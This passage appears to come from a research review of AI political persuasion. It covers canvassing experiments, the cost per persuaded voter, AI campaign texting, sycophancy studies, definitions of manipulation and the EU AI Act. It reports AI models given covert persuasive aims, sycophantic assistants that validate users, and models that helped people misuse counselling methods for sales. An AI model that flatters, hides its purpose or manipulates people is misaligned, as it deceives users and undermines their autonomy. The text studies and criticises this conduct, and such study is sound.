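Canvassers' effects don't always last either. In a trial in Los Angeles County, a community organisation talked with registered voters in mostly white neighbourhoods about reducing the number of people in jail. *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*, Brock-Petroshius's doctoral dissertation on the trial, reports more than 1,400 of these conversations. Half of the voters assigned to a deep canvass heard explicitly about racism against Black people in the legal system, and the other half got a script that did not mention race. As in Miami, the trial had a placebo group and surveys that appeared unrelated to the canvass.

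Brock-Petroshius and Gilens report the final results in *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025). Both scripts increased support for reducing the jail population a week later, but the effects held up poorly after voters saw a counter-message, and again at six months. The Miami conversations about transgender people narrowly passed the same kind of test.

We can't tell from the trial which script's effects last longer. In a 2024 conference paper, Brock-Petroshius reported that only the script that didn't mention race worked after a week, and that only the one about racism worked two months later, after voters had seen a message from the Sheriff's department. The dissertation describes the two scripts as about equally effective, and the published article reports that both worked after a week. Because the results vary this much between analyses of the same trial, the difference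 between the scripts is probably too small for the trial to measure.

Opposition may have worn the effect down, since a sheriff has authority on crime and voters hear about crime all the time. But opposition doesn't always do this, because the effect of the 2018 immigration canvass lasted through weeks of warnings about a migrant caravan. It is safest to conclude that the effects of a deep canvass can last for months on some issues, and that we can't use an AI's result on one issue to predict how long its effect would last on another.

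### More than one conversation

A campaign that uses an AI can have more than one conversation with each person. Sheen suggests that repeated sessions might make a change more stable, and Crabtree and colleagues suggest reinforcement, possibly by people. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. No one seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to have either one or several persuasive AI conversations on the same issue and then followed them over time.

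Repeating the conversations could matter a good deal. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40 percent of the total survives until the next one. After the first month, 4 points are left. The second conversation raises this to 14, of which 5.6 survive. The effect would eventually settle at about 6.7 points just before each conversation and 16.7 just after it.

These figures are probably too high, because a second conversation is unlikely to add as much as the first. The AI will already have used its best facts, and the people who were easiest to persuade will already have changed their minds. Some participants may also get annoyed and stop replying. But a reminder may work better than calculated if part of each effect fades very slowly, because each conversation would then leave a change in attitude that hardly needs renewing.

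Hruschka and Appel's results suggest that listening might help by bringing people back for more conversations. Researchers could test this by offering people several conversations with either an AI that only argues or one that also listens, then comparing everyone assigned to each group, including those who stopped after the first conversation.

AI studies would also need to show participants a counter-message before the follow-up, as the researchers in Miami and Los Angeles did. None of the AI teams appears to have done this. In a real campaign, an opponent could also use an AI to talk to the same people the following week.

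## From survey experiments to ordinary conversations

Researchers paid the participants in most of the AI experiments, which gave them a good reason to reply. In a real campaign, people can ignore a chatbot, which then has no chance to change their minds, and those who talk to it may not act any differently afterwards. Many people also talk regularly with AI assistants that aren't part of a campaign but tend to agree with their users.

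### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* uses political scientist John Zaller's idea that persuasion has two steps, in which a person must first receive a message and then accept it. An experiment with paid participants measures only the second step. Chen and colleagues, whose chatbot argued for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, tried to estimate the cost of both steps.

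The researchers started from their own finding that, about a month after the conversation, the share of people who supported lower fees was still roughly 5 percentage points higher than in the control group, whether people had talked with the chatbot or watched the teacher's video. They then worked out what it would cost to reach people. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, repeated this with an offer of $1 per conversation, and calculated the price of recruiting through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. They used the price of unskippable YouTube advertisements to estimate the cost of ordinary campaigning.

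| How the campaign reaches people | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement and $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The language model accounted for only about $0.05 of the $3.68. Almost all the rest went to finding someone willing to talk. A better model would therefore save a campaign money mainly by persuading more of the people it talks to.

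The $100 figure for advertising assumes that a real advertisement would keep only 1 percent of the effect measured in the survey. Participants had to watch the video and pay attention to it, so a real advertisement would presumably do less. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The researchers used the lowest, which reduced the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one voter in every 2,000 viewers. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots.

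Chen and colleagues had reason to be pessimistic about the advertisement, since campaign advertising usually has very small effects in real elections and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they assumed the chatbot would keep 100 percent of its survey effect, even though they noticed that people who came through Meta engaged with it less than Prolific participants did. If both lost the same proportion of their effects, the chatbot would cost roughly 50 to 75 times as much as the advertisement.

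That probably underrates the chatbot, since someone who has chosen to chat will likely pay more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. Still, the advertisement needs to keep only a little over 2 percent of its effect to beat the cheapest chatbot on cost, even if the chatbot keeps all of its own. So the estimate doesn't show that AI is the cheaper way to persuade voters.

Reaching enough people is also a problem. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so conversations with all of them would win about 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would win an estimated 57,000 supporters. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 supporters under the pessimistic assumption,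 or 294,000 under the median expert's assumption.

### Offering people a conversation with an AI

People may turn down a chatbot because it is a machine, or because they don't want anyone to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested these reasons separately with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. In February and March 2026, participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether they would talk with a person or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade them.

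The table shows how each feature changed people's answers on seven-point scales, with the American result first and the British one second.

| Answer | Persuading instead of informing | AI instead of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | −0.18 / −0.23 | 0.02 / −0.03 |
| Feeling that the outreach threatens their freedom | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.19 / 0.27 |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
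| Wish to avoid the campaign in future | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.38 / 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.48 |

People disliked the idea of an AI canvasser but were no less interested in talking to one. The intervals rule out a drop in interest of more than about 0.2 points in either country. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that interest had little room to fall because the average was already below the middle of the scale. The level of interest fits reasonably well with Lira Luttges and colleagues' finding that Americans would do more to avoid a human opponent than an AI one. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations also reacted relatively well to the AI when asked about taking part.

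A campaign that counted only replies would see no difference between a chatbot and a volunteer, and could easily miss that some of the people it contacted had come to think less of the campaign. People viewed an AI that openly tried to persuade them most negatively. The researchers had also expected the penalty for using AI to be larger when the campaign was trying to persuade, and the penalty for persuasion to be larger when the campaign used AI, but they found no sign of this. In Britain, the penalty for using AI was larger on several measures when the campaign only wanted to inform.

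In a deep canvass, admitting the aim of persuasion may put people off more than using AI does. A canvasser begins by asking for the voter's opinion, and people might react differently if the first sentence were "I would like to change your mind." But these participants were judging a short description, and all of them were imagining a campaign on the other side. We can't tell how many would have answered a real message, or whether they would still have resented the chatbot after talking with it.

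### Texting voters in 2026

American campaigns have started trying AI conversations with voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided, hoping to help the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. More than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied (Wisconsin Public Radio, *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). The conversations took place in less than three weeks (Deseret News, 2026).

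The reply rate was about 0.9 percent, much the same as on Meta. Vector Political, another company in the business, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. A partner at the company also says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. Both figures could be right if the company counts only longer exchanges as conversations, since 10 to 20 percent of those who respond exchange ten or more texts.

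By contrast, canvassers in the 2018 immigration campaign reached 30 percent of the people on their list. Those people had already answered a survey, so they may have been easier to reach than most, but the gap is very large. A campaign can make up for a low response rate by sending more texts, at the risk of annoying the 99 percent who don't respond.

Taylor won easily, but we can't tell from the result whether the chatbot helped. If it had worked as well as Chen and colleagues' chatbot did on paid participants, 10,000 conversations would have produced about 500 votes based on the effect measured after five weeks, or 1,300 based on the immediate effect of about 13 points. Undecided voters may be easier to persuade than those participants, but people who reply to a campaign text may already have been leaning towards its candidate.

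The conversations don't appear to have been deep canvasses. One opening message asked whether the voter had questions about Taylor's record and offered a virtual assistant to answer them, whereas a deep canvasser would have asked what the voter thought. The assistant, built by a company called Convos, draws its answers from material the campaign supplies, so it is closer to persuading by giving information than by listening.

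Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, described AI texting as another way of making people "feel seen and listened to", according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. A voter might feel heard in such an exchange, but the agents also record what voters care about, and campaigns use this to shape later messages.

It is hard to tell how widespread the practice became, because many candidates don't want to advertise it. Convos said it worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its target of 100 by July 2026. All these figures come from companies or groups with something to sell or promote.

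No one seems to have published a field trial that randomly assigned voters to an election campaign's AI canvasser. The closest study is Offer-Westort and colleagues' test of an automated agent on social media, which mostly sent prewritten messages. A campaign could run a better test by copying the Miami design. It would send everyone the same opening text, then randomly assign the voters who replied to either the real conversation or one about something else. If 10,000 people replied and one in ten of them answered a later survey, the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. It might miss effects like those of human canvassers, which were less than half that size among everyone who answered the door.

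### Signing a petition

A changed opinion matters to a campaign mostly if people act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as pig farming, facial recognition and child poverty. They ran the experiments with 14,779 UK adults in September 2025 and March 2026, using models including GPT-4.1 and, in the second experiment, Claude Opus 4.6. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation.

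People who talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first, they also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation. A wish to please the researchers explains signing less convincingly than it explains a rating on a scale, because signers had to give their email address to a campaign group.

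The instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, models told to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models with other instructions. But the two groups raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the best for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures:

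| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Combine any of the other seven | 23.7 pp |
| Plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Move step by step from shared values to a pledge | 20.6 pp |
| Give information about the issue | 16.2 pp |

Hackenburg and colleagues also report that effects on opinions and on signing were uncorrelated, both across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment (r = 0.05) and across the eight strategies in the second (r = 0.18). These correlations compare groups, so they can't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. They are also too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong relationship, with rough intervals of −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8. The information strategy's poor performance is better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things.

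The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. Someone who already opposes facial recognition may learn nothing from another statistic about it, but may never have got round to signing a petition.

This suggests a better use for motivational interviewing in politics than the one Argyle and colleagues tried. They asked GPT-4 to draw out reasons for a position that people rejected or had no view on. Supporters who haven't acted are more like smokers who want to quit. The two most successful single strategies also resemble the later stages of motivational interviewing, when the counsellor moves from the client's reasons to a commitment and then a plan. But the resemblance is loose, because the models had instructions to get a signature and hide that aim, while a counsellor is supposed to serve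 the client's purposes. The two strategies also beat the information strategy by only 4 or 5 points, about the margin of error for comparing two groups of 1,000.

Signing a petition also takes only a minute. Jörke and colleagues' exercise coach, which did use motivational interviewing, had no visible effect on activity over four weeks, and people may need more than a good conversation to keep doing something difficult.

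### Giving to Save the Children

In the donation experiment of their contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, each of the 2,888 participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

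Relative to a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI led by 14.7 pence because six percentage points more people gave something and those who gave, gave more.

Information worked surprisingly well in the donation experiment, given that it did relatively badly with petitions. This may be because the donation model described what the participant's own money would do, whereas the petition models described the problem. But the researchers didn't compare instructions in the donation experiment, so the same model might have done as well with another approach.

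Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all fourteen questions about what might have moved them, including whether it had helped them form a plan. They also found it more empathetic. Such uniform ratings probably reflect a general feeling that the conversation was good, and we can't use them to identify which part of it raised the money.

The experiment also differs quite a bit from real fundraising. AppcoUK's donors gave an average of £36.50 each of their own money. The participants were dividing a pound that they had just received, and the canvassers had to type.

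The effect on giving was no longer detectable months later, but fading matters less for actions than for attitudes. The charity keeps the first donation even if the donor later has a change of mind, and a petition's organisers keep the signature and the email address. An AI whose effects hardly last could therefore still help a campaign that needs one action on one day.

### Assistants that take your side

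Some voters go to the AI themselves, which removes the problem of reaching them. *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), a page from the campaign technology investor Higher Ground Labs, describes polling in which 15 percent of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. People also take personal problems to general assistants, which have no campaign script and often just tell them they are right.

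Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common it was in 11 models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

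The researchers then asked 800 people to remember a real conflict and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic version, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the others used a version that did not. Those with the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (interval 0.81 to 1.26). Their willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising, was 0.49 points lower (interval 0.22 to 0.75). The differences were larger, at 2.07 and 1.34 points, among 804 people who only read a reply about an imaginary conflict.

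These figures compare two AIs, with no control group that talked to neither, so the sycophantic version may have made people more certain, or the other version may have given them doubts. Willingness to apologise is also only an intention, and the petition experiments showed that actions can follow a different pattern. But the comparison shows that an assistant's habit of taking sides affects how people see their own disputes, even when nobody has set out to persuade them.

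Something similar may happen with political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a September 2025 paper by Rathje, Ye and colleagues that *Pander Score* (2026) cites, reports that sycophantic models make people's attitudes more extreme and make them overconfident. By contrast, Itzchakov and colleagues' good listeners made people's views of vaccination cards less extreme. Repetition might widen the difference. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) proposes that people who receive constant praise from an AI become more likely to ignore feedback that contradicts it, though this is a theory, not an experimental result.

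### Accepting a person without endorsing the view

Validation and nonjudgmental listening can sound alike because both are warm and neither involves an argument. A nonjudgmental listener wants to understand the speaker's view and accepts that they hold it, while a validating listener also tells them it is correct.

Suppose a man says that he stopped speaking to his sister after she missed his wedding. A validating assistant replies that he was right to protect himself. A good listener might say, "It hurt that she wasn't there," and ask what has happened since. He can agree that it hurt without deciding whether he treated her fairly, and he may go on to mention that she was ill at the time, which he has less reason to do after being told he was right.

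In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the model answers that the user's actions make sense. A counsellor trained in motivational interviewing would hear the user's remark as the beginning of change talk and ask what felt wrong. The model's reassurance cuts off a thought that might have led to an apology. In the experiments, the sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which is close to the opposite of perspective-taking.

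Acceptance is sometimes hard to distinguish from agreement. Cheng and colleagues note that a neutral reply can imply approval if the model offers advice without questioning how the user has described the situation. By that standard, a canvasser who lets a hostile remark about immigrants pass might also seem to endorse it. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem in their main measure by counting only explicit approval. Itzchakov and colleagues' listeners avoided it by saying at the start that they disagreed. If an assistant hasn't stated a view, the user has less reason to distinguish its acceptance from agreement.

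In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make the models more sycophantic without intending to. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot suggests that people will come back to an assistant that argues against them, but one that simply agreed with them might have been even more popular.

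## When a gentle conversation counts as manipulation

A chatbot that listens patiently and says only true things may still change someone's opinion in a way they would resent if they knew how it had worked. Whether this is manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Subverting reason, hiding the influence, exploiting a weakness

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which restricts their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, compares the main attempts to define manipulation.

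Many accounts of manipulation start from the idea that it interferes with reason. Joseph Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* that it leaves a person's options unchanged but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If this means that manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether, it fits subliminal advertising but hardly any conversation. Counting any influence that isn't strictly rational would be too broad, because it would include appeals to the Golden Rule, which ask people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. Few would call that manipulation, and the canvassers' compassion question works in much the same way.

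Massimo Renzo (2025) gives a more precise account, in which manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, so that those efforts fall short. On this account, an appeal to feeling can be acceptable if the feeling suits the facts.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators exploit weak points in how people make decisions. The main objection to their definition is that a lot of manipulation is obvious. For example, parents whose teenager nags them for a new phone know they are being manipulated.

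Joel Rudinow's article *Manipulation* (1978) counts an influence as manipulative if it works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the other person, such as difficulty saying no. This definition covers more cases, including nagging, but it doesn't explain what deceiving people has in common with wearing them down. Robert Noggle (2025) suggests that both lead people into a mistake, such as a false belief, an unsuitable emotion, or a choice against their own better judgment.

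For Michael Klenk (2022), manipulation depends on the manipulator's attitude. On this account, a manipulator doesn't care whether a method of influence shows people good reasons, as long as it works. A campaign that chose its chatbot's instructions purely by how many minds they changed would fit this description, even if every message were true.

### Harm from the process and from the outcome

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, adapted these ideas to text written by AI. Under their definition, an output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

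1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do.
2. It does this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to weaken people's ability to decide well and for themselves.

They call damage to that ability a process harm, and it occurs whatever the person ends up deciding. An outcome harm comes from the result. If an AI uses sound evidence to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person develops an eating disorder, that is an outcome harm without a process harm. A voter whom a chatbot tricks into feeling kinder towards immigrants has suffered a process harm, even if the result is good.

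El-Sayed and colleagues list politeness, mirroring and simulated empathy among the ways an AI builds rapport. They think rapport carries some inherent risk, because people who trust a speaker are more open to tricks as well as good arguments. They see little inherent harm in personalisation, since giving someone reasons that suit their situation is part of good advice.

Several members of the team later revised this work to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) still hold that manipulation always involves a process harm. They count an outcome harm only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. This test is hard to apply to politics, where people disagree about which opinions are in a person's interests.

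To measure the process, they looked for eight cues in the model's replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The list does not include warmth or selective questions. In the public policy experiments, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one cue when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when they gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions. Susser and colleagues could object that both versions were manipulative throughout, because the model hid its goal.

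### A chatbot asks about a voter's father

Suppose a campaign wants lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, and its chatbot says so in its first message. It asks a voter about his family. He says his father drove a night bus so that the children could finish school. The chatbot replies, "He gave up a lot so that you could study." It then tells him about an immigrant who cleans offices at night and whose daughter has a college place but can't afford the fees. The woman is real, her situation is typical, and she agreed to let the campaign tell her story. The chatbot asks whether this affects how he sees the policy.

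This is hard to call manipulation under any of the definitions. The voter knows the chatbot's goal. The similarity between the two parents gives him a real, though not decisive, reason to care about the daughter. Loving one's father is not a weakness. He may not realise at first that the question about his family was meant to prepare him for the story, but he could easily work it out afterwards.

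If the chatbot says it is collecting memories for a local history project when it is really trying to change the person's attitudes, it is clearly using both hidden influence and deception. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation by AI, likewise treats a gap between the stated and real purpose as a central sign of manipulation.

A chatbot that simply doesn't mention its aim is a less clear case. A canvasser who asks what a voter thinks of a policy hasn't said they want to change the voter's mind, but few voters would be surprised to learn that they do. A useful test, from Alan Strudler (2005), is whether the influence works only because the person is unaware of it. The AI conversations about conspiracy theories seem to pass, because warning people beforehand made no clear difference, but an AI deep canvass might not.

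If the cleaner doesn't exist and the chatbot presents her as real, all the definitions count the conversation as manipulative. The voter treats her story as evidence and can't easily find out that it's invented. Some of the AI experiments may have used such stories. A campaign could avoid the deception by having the chatbot begin with "Imagine a woman who...", which makes the story an exercise in imagination, like the Golden Rule. But even a true story can mislead if the campaign searched a thousand families for the most pitiable one.

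Professed empathy is a subtler problem. When the chatbot says "He gave up a lot," it makes a true statement about the father, but "I'm so moved by what he did" is a claim about the chatbot's own feelings. El-Sayed and colleagues consider AI systems incapable of emotions, so in their view any display of feeling risks deceiving someone. A voter who takes it as politeness isn't deceived, but a lonely voter may believe it, and the chatbot would then be exploiting a weakness as well as deceiving.

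Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy are stricter, since they forbid appeals to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. A canvasser who cares about immigrants can meet this condition, but a chatbot without emotions can't, even if its story is honest, unless we count the emotions of the people who run it.

It makes surprisingly little difference who benefits. The operator might be a student lender that expects more customers if fees fall, and says so, or the voter's granddaughter might qualify for the lower fees. Under most of the definitions, the answer is the same in both cases, because they concern how the influence works. Anne Barnhill's (2014) is an exception, as it refers to lapses that are typically or probably against the person's interests. But most people think it can be wrong to manipulate someone even for their own good. The lender's profit matters mainly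 because it gives the lender a motive to hide things.

The table applies four of the definitions to these versions and to another in which the chatbot asks about the father because the campaign knows he died last month. The answers are interpretations, because none of the philosophers discussed this case.

| Version of the conversation | Renzo: interferes with reasons | Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Rudinow: deception or weakness | El-Sayed and colleagues: manipulative output |
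|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim, true story, no claim to feelings | No | No | No | No |
| False aim | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invented story told as true | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claim to feelings | If it sways him | If he believes it | If he believes it or is lonely | Some risk |
| Question aimed at his grief | Probably | If he can't tell | Yes | Probably |
| Operator profits and says so | No | No | No | No |

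### When a counsellor should stay neutral

Who benefits matters far more in motivational interviewing (MI). In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, Miller (2012) asks counsellors to decide consciously whether to steer a client towards a particular choice or to stay neutral, which Miller calls equipoise. Miller thinks a counsellor should not influence a client's decision about whether to have children, but should steer a client who injects a mixture of heroin and methamphetamine. Miller would also steer a client who drives drunk, partly to protect other people, and is less certain about a teenager deciding whether to use condoms.

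Miller likes a test suggested by a colleague, Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, then asks whether she would be happy for the counsellor to have no opinion about what the client does.

A counsellor who chooses neutrality explores the reasons for and against a decision equally, in an exercise called a decisional balance. This affects which of the client's remarks the counsellor asks about, reflects back and summarises. Clients sometimes try to escape the decision by asking what the counsellor would do. UNC School of Medicine's *Counseling with Neutrality* (2025) advises counsellors to acknowledge the discomfort and remind the client that the counsellor has chosen to stay neutral.

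A counsellor with a personal stake in the client's choice shouldn't use motivational interviewing (MI) at all. In *Ten things that motivational interviewing is not*, Miller and Rollnick write that the change must be in the client's interest, and that it would be unethical to use MI to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or get people to consent to research. They repeated this in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI* after a diamond company advertised for a motivational interviewer to help it sell more.

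In motivational interviewing, the counsellor decides which of the client's remarks to pursue, and the client has to trust that judgment. A counsellor on commission has an incentive to pursue the remarks that lead to a sale.

### Whether a campaign or a seller could follow these rules

A seller's chatbot can't follow these rules because the company that wrote its instructions profits from the sale, even though the model doesn't. In the same way, a shop profits when an assistant on a fixed salary sells a ring. A health service's chatbot for smokers could follow the rules, as long as the service doesn't profit from the nicotine patches it recommends.

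A political campaign has a somewhat better case. Its staff may sincerely believe in lower college fees for undocumented immigrants, who would benefit more than the staff would. Miller's willingness to steer a drunk driver suggests that other people's welfare can justify taking a side, though this is hard to reconcile with the rule that the change must be in the client's own interest. But almost everyone wants drunk drivers to stop, while people disagree about the fees. Moyers's waitress might well want a counsellor to stay neutral on the issue. The campaign also wants votes for its own benefit.

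A campaign's chatbot could stay within the rules by going through both sides of a ballot question with voters. Few campaigns would pay for that, but an election authority might.

Black and Forsberg (2020) point out in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* that good intentions are not enough to justify using motivational interviewing (MI). A cancer doctor with no selfish motive may steer a patient towards more chemotherapy in the mistaken belief that it is best for them. The client wanting the outcome is not enough either, because a bookmaker could use MI to encourage a thrill-seeker to bet. Black and Forsberg conclude that MI's principles can't settle when to use it. People also have to consider the likely benefits, the effect on autonomy and the institution behind the conversation.

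Older language models helped users break the founders' rule when asked. Kong and Moon (2025), in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, asked five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, how to use MI to sell products. All five helped with neutral products such as diamonds and phones, usually without warning, but refused most requests about alcohol and tobacco. They seem to have reacted to the harm a product could do rather than to the misuse of a counselling method. They didn't lack knowledge of MI, since GPT-4o scored 95 percent on a test of it. Adding an instruction to think about the purpose and ethics of MI improved their answers.

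### Whose reasons are they?

Defenders of MI can reply that drawing out people's own reasons respects their autonomy more than arguing with them does. An argument brings in outside reasons that the listener often can't check. Participants in the contest between AI and expert persuaders were poor at spotting false claims. The bus driver's son doesn't have to check what his father did, because he already knows.

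Miller and Rollnick also hold that motivational interviewing can't create a motivation that isn't there. GPT-4's interviews about immigration had no detectable effect on opinion, which is consistent with this. If an interview can't change people's opinion unless they have their own reasons to change it, it leaves them freer to keep that opinion than a conversation that supplies reasons whether or not they have any.

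Deep canvassers also prefer listening over arguing, partly out of respect and partly because they think it works better. In a Common Dreams article, Eboni Taggart, who trains canvassers, says of statistics and talking points, "We believe that stuff shuts people down." Under Klenk's definition, a canvasser who chose stories only because they seemed more effective, without caring whether they gave voters good reasons, would be manipulating those voters.

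The reply to this defence is that the reasons may be the voter's own, but someone else chooses which ones to emphasise. Suppose the bus driver's son also says that he paid his own fees in full and thinks it unfair for others to pay less. The chatbot asks more about his father and ignores the remark about fees. It then sums up his view as a belief that hard-working families deserve a chance. He agrees, because he does believe that. The summary leaves out his objection about fees, even though the chatbot hasn't said anything false or argued with him.

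Black and Forsberg make this criticism of MI itself, arguing that drawing out the reasons for one choice can play down good reasons against it, so that the person never deliberates properly. They also doubt that MI works only when the goal fits the person's values, because encouraging any remark in favour of a change may influence what the person does.

Miller advises counsellors who want to stay neutral to balance their questions, which would be unnecessary if one-sided questions had no effect. A counsellor can easily favour one side by accident. Charles Truax (1966) analysed transcripts of sessions by Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred counselling, and found that Rogers responded selectively to what clients said, although Rogers denied it. If Rogers didn't notice, a voter talking to a chatbot probably won't either, because he sees only the questions it asks and not the ones it might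 have asked about his other remarks.

In *Comments on "MI in Equipoise"* (2012), Miller observes that people are more uncomfortable with steering when the person being steered doesn't know it. We would expect this if hiding the influence is part of what makes manipulation wrong.

Having to choose what to follow up on doesn't excuse a listener who chooses in order to get a particular result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges" with the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

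The strength of this criticism depends on how far people are persuaded by the reasons an AI draws out of them, which nobody has established. Using selective questions to steer someone may be disrespectful even if it has little effect, but if the effect is large, whoever chooses the questions has a lot of power over the answer. Defenders of MI therefore can't claim both that self-persuasion is very effective and that the questioner hardly influences the result.

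Deep canvassers also steer conversations, and Commons Library's *Deep Canvassing to Counter Disinformation* includes spotting opportunities to "pivot the conversation" among the skills volunteers need to learn. But canvassers also argue openly for their position and may point out contradictions in what the voter has said, so the voter can see both sides. An AI could go further by asking for the voter's best reason against the policy and including it in the summary.

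Some manipulation may be justified. Black and Forsberg accept a risk of it when counsellors encourage people to take medicine that prevents HIV, because the benefits are large. Shlomo Cohen (2025) counts even everyday ways of putting a nervous person at ease as manipulation, and sees nothing wrong with most of them. A campaign against prejudice could also argue that its benefits justify some manipulation. But on the common view that manipulation always counts against an action, even when something else outweighs it, the campaign should use a method without manipulation if one is available. The story in Santoro and colleagues' experiment worked just as well without high-quality listening, so a campaign could tell a true story, openly explain its purpose, and probably lose little of the effect.

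## What present safeguards catch and miss

A chatbot that hides its purpose or invents a story may meet several definitions of manipulation and still be legal. Lawmakers have mostly regulated what is easier to establish, such as whether someone was harmed or knew they were talking to a machine. The European Union's AI Act has rules on both.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break it into four conditions. A practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

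1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

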